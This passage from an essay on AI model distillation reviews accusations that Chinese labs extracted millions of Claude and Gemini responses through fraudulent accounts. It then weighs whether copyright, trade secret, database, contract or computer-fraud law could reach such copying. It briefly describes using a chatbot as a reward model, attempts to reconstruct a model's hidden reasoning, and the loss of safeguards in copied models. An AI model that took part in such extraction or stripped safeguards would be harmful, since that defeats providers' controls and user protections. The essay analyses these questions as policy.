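- In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI labs of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026)).
- The same month, OpenAI told US lawmakers that one of the three, DeepSeek, was trying to "free-ride" on American models (The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026)).
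- Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model and called it intellectual property theft (The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*).
- In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026)).

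US security agencies made similar accusations in September. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

In its February complaint, Anthropic said that DeepSeek had used some of its requests to have Claude grade answers against rubrics, which made Claude a reward model for DeepSeek's training. If physicians' judgments had shaped how Claude grades medical answers, DeepSeek could have benefited from them without paying a physician. But DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the 16 million exchanges in the complaint, and grading was one of several uses. The other two labs mostly wanted help with coding, software tools and reasoning.

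This kind of copying could still reduce the supply of annotations. In the earlier example, a lab would pay $3.3m for data worth $4m to it, but only if competitors didn't have the same data. If competitors can learn enough from the lab's chatbot within a few months, the lab may not order the data, even if the file itself is perfectly protected.

It is uncertain how much rivals gain from distillation. Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges with Claude than the other two labs, yet its models are among China's strongest. The labs that complain about distillation have kept ordering expert data. Some copying of safety judgments might be useful, since more chatbots would then warn people on warfarin about ibuprofen. Anthropic, however, expects models made this way to lose safeguards. The outcome probably depends on whether the copier wants those judgments.

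### Whether any property right applies

Existing property rights hardly apply to distillation. American copyright doesn't recognise an AI system as an author, and Philipp (2026) concludes in *From Prompt to Clone* that distillation is unlikely to infringe copyright. Even if an output qualified for copyright, the companies' terms would already have assigned it to the user. Copyright may protect the wording of a physician's rubric, but a chatbot can apply the rubric without repeating that wording. Sokhansanj considers patents a poor fit too, because the copier may not use any patented method.

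Developers in the United States rely on trade secrets and contracts to protect a model's internal weights, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026). Europe's database right can cover indirect copying, so it might apply if a chatbot recited a large part of a protected database. But the chatbot's judgment of two new answers would not have been in that database. No court appears to have decided whether the right applies to a model's outputs.

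Lawyers disagree most about trade secrets. The law generally allows people to work out a secret by studying a product, and Guan, in *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation*, sees this as a gap in protection against distillation. Mondaq's *Understanding AI distillation in the trade secret context* sets out the opposing argument, which treats everything the model has learned as the secret. On this view, distillation differs from taking apart a machine you have bought, because the AI company keeps its model and sells only controlled access to it.

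That argument has some force for information the company hides, such as a model's full reasoning, which Anthropic says one of the Chinese labs tried to reconstruct. It is much weaker for an ordinary verdict that A is safer than B, because the company gives that to any customer who asks. Sokhansanj discusses *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court allowed a trade secret claim over the mass copying of life insurance quotes from a website. The case gives only limited support to a claim against distillation, because the quotes came from a private database and the defendants had also allegedly copied software code.

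Contracts are the clearest basis for a claim, but if a customer publishes a million outputs and another developer trains on them, the AI company has no contract with that developer. The vendor that recruited the physicians is in a weaker position because it has no contract with either the customer or the developer. It would also have to show that a chatbot's answers about warfarin came from its physicians rather than from the many medical texts containing the same information.

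Sokhansanj wants the law to target the deception instead. Under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, breaking a website's terms is generally not an offence, but using false accounts to regain access after being cut off might be. Like the Chinese and Japanese rules on unfair competition, this approach restricts a copier's conduct without giving anyone ownership of the outputs. It would not cover a paying customer who breaks the terms under their real name.

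A new property right in annotations would reach distillation only if it covered every model that had learned from them and every label those models wrote. It would then be far broader than a right against copying a file. A university that used a commercial chatbot to label safety data might need permission from the chatbot's developer and from vendors it had never heard of. Sokhansanj also objects that AI companies learned from everyone else's writing, so a right to stop others learning from their models would concentrate power in a few firms.

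The US government has taken positions that are hard to reconcile with a property right in labels written by AI models. *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) describes how the Justice Department argued on 1 September 2026, in the New York Times's suit against OpenAI, that training on copyrighted text is fair use. Klaassen thinks the government can't consistently defend that and also condemn Chinese labs for training on the outputs of American models. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the government is objecting to the use of fraudulent accounts, but that objection doesn't support ownership of what a model has learned.

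A narrower, bipartisan House bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026). The institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on.
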